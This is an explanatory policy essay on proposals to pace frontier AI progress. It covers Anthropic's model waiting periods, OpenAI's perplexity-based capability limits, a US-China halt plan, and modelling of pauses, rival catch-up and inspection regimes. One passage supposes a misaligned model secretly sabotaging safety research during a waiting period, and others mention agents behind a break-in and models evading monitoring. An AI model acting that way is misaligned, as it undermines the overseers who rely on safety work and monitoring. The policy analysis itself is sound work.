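Companies have nonetheless accepted some delays for safety. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) says that Anthropic, acting on its own, postponed its next model's pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed full internal use of one. The delay freed staff for security work, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in the company's systems.

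According to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost".

In Gan's model, finishing the takeoff period six weeks late would lower a company's chance of winning the prize from 33 to 31 percent. A company could absorb a few such delays, but it would soon fall well behind if it took one with every new AI model.

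*Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, doubts that Anthropic's latest delay set the company back much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. It released new models in September and November, and its shares rose by about 7 percent on the day the delay made headlines, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day. The post accepts that the delay was probably real, because Anthropic had disclosed it in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. An earlier delay seems to have set Anthropic back more. The company held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

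All these delays came when companies still gave up fairly little by waiting, so they are weak evidence that a company would accept the same delay when a month covers a quarter of the takeoff range. But in Gan's baseline, early pauses also do the most good, so a small sacrifice now could matter more than a large one later.

### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

Amodei also wants to limit how quickly AI can improve itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. He wants the law to require all leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait.

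Because the wait applies to each new model, it slows progress most when new models come quickly. Suppose a company trains one model in each quarter of the takeoff range. The first quarter takes 11 months and the last takes one month, so a 14-day wait would lengthen the first by about 4 percent and the last by nearly half. A wait of 60 to 90 days would stretch the last quarter to three or four months. The real delay would be shorter, since the company could continue its research with older models.

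The wait also gives people time to study a model before it can influence its successor, which could interrupt the misalignment cycle. Two weeks may be too short, since OpenAI took eleven days to notice the agents behind the July break-in. The exemption for safety work is another weakness, because a misaligned model could use the two weeks to secretly sabotage research meant to make its successor safe.

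Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days per model generation hopelessly inadequate. If there are six generations between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, the waits would add only 84 days. By the same arithmetic, the proposed legal minimum would add 12 to 18 months. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop even if its rivals don't.

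Amodei thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology's benefits are great, and that developers can make it safe. He hopes that a leading company with good safety practices will push others to copy them. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing to stay in the lead also pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence.

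Zvi Mowshowitz also criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with some congressional offices. His *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said that the draft left out some ideas, including pacing, partly because they were so new, and that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into law. Some politicians want to go much further. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI with Senator Bernie Sanders.

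Other critics think the plan goes too far. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the objections of Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil. Le Pogam argues that Amodei would give officials enormous power over AI without explaining how to keep those officials in check. Established companies with large legal teams could also shape the rules to keep out newcomers. Some academics doubt that there is anything to slow down. Scientific American quotes the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who thinks AI companies have joined a "hype train" about self-improvement. If Riedl is right, a waiting period would do little good but also little harm, because new models would arrive many months apart anyway.

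Someone also has to check that companies observe a waiting period. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, people from an outside organisation such as METR who have the same kind of access as employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, which partly answers the complaint that nobody outside the company can see its schedule. Evaluators would still have to judge which research counts as safety work, since much safety research also makes models more capable.

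### Limits on capability

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first, the main test would be how well people can monitor the models.

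Such a limit, unlike a waiting period, has no effect until a model reaches it, and could then halt progress until the safeguards are ready. In principle, companies could slow down at the level they consider most dangerous, but they would first have to agree on how to measure capability.

OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower number is better. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity in November. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that his plan doesn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it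 or who would verify it.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomes the data OpenAI published but objects that loss measures only pretraining. Reinforcement learning after pretraining can make a model far more capable without changing its loss. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, 2026).

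| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is much more capable. Such a limit might also make AI less safe by pushing companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can encourage reward-seeking. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also worries companies could use their time under the limit to find better training methods. Progress might then surge as soon as the limit rose.

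A limit on perplexity would still slow progress somewhat, because pretraining matters again. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining results hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, but have improved greatly since. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates the possible effect using open models, which anyone can download. Among reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as among the best open models overall, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. If this also holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

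Slowing to half speed might not be enough during an intelligence explosion. If progress were ten times as fast as today, halving its pace would still leave it five times as fast. In the earlier illustration, danger began to grow with capability at only about three times today's pace.

Members of the AI Futures Project support limits on perplexity as part of a larger plan. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider such limits useful but weaker than other options, partly because companies could manipulate the measure. For instance, a company could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter "Z" and so would presumably predict ordinary text badly. Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a waiting period before a company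 uses a new model to develop the next.

### A halt agreed between countries

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a much longer delay. According to the summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause frontier development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

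| Proposal | When it would slow progress | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | It includes no limit on speed | Companies can race as before |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | After each new frontier model, so mostly late in takeoff | Binds one company |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days by law | The same, but for longer | Doesn't bind foreign rivals |
| OpenAI's capability limits | When models reach agreed thresholds | Needs a reliable measure of capability |
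| Plan A | From 2029, with a full pause near the end of takeoff | Secret projects |

Plan A would prevent the steps beyond top-expert level for five years, so it suits the view that danger peaks with mild or moderate superintelligence. It would reduce state hazard less, because people would live with expert-level AI throughout the pause.

### How soon a rival could catch up

A country that pauses alone has limited time before a rival overtakes it. In Gan's scenario, a rival that starts six months behind would take 12 months to catch up, because about 81 percent of its initial progress comes from learning what the leader has already discovered, and there is less left to learn as the gap closes.

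A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent, almost as much as a joint pause, which lowers it to 27 percent. But a joint pause can last longer, and a two-year one lowers the risk to 7 percent. These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes the takeoff period. If the danger in each country instead lasts until that country completes it, a two-year joint pause leaves the risk at 79 percent.

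National rules can backfire if a foreign rival keeps racing. In Gan's model, letting only older AI models do AI research, a rule similar to Amodei's waiting period, makes the leader's systems safer but raises the global risk from 80 to 87 percent. The delay comes late, so the rival catches up when both countries have very capable and dangerous systems. Reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research spreads the delay more evenly and, in one version, lowers the global risk to 41 percent.

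Better security would give the leader more time. If the rival learned from the leader half as fast, the leader could pause for about 15 months instead of 12, and the risk would fall by a further 11 percentage points. Halving the growth of the rival's research capacity, for instance by restricting its access to chips, would lower the risk by only about 5 points. Anthropic's decision to delay a model until the company can better protect it from theft may therefore also benefit others.

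### How long an agreement could last

Under Plan A, both countries would declare their computing power. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train models only in audited facilities. Gan asks whether a country that discovered cheating would still have time to respond.

The time a secret project would need to reach the leader's level shrinks during a pause because both countries keep adding chips. A project started on the first day would need 12 months, but one started after two years would need only 5.7 months. The countries therefore need increasingly intensive monitoring to deter cheating, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months.

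| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Responding to cheating takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The rival has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

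None of these agreements would last for Plan A's five years. The exact dates mean little, because Gan had no evidence for how much each country values winning and chose illustrative figures. In the model, the time to respond shrinks only because computing power grows, so a pause could last longer if inspectors also enforced a limit on new chips.

Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every violation. At the start of the main example, a 32 percent chance of discovering a secret project in time is enough to make cheating not worth the risk. If a country cheated anyway, it would succeed about two times in three. A government that finds those odds unacceptable would need much more monitoring than deterrence alone requires.

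A country must also believe that its rival would respond to cheating by restarting its own programme. The main example assumes that racing is only moderately dangerous. When Gan uses the scenario's own 80 percent risk from a race, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat isn't believable and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Safety research eventually makes the threat believable, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If developing at full speed carries a 25 percent risk, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement can last only a few days, or about five months if monitoring costs half as much.
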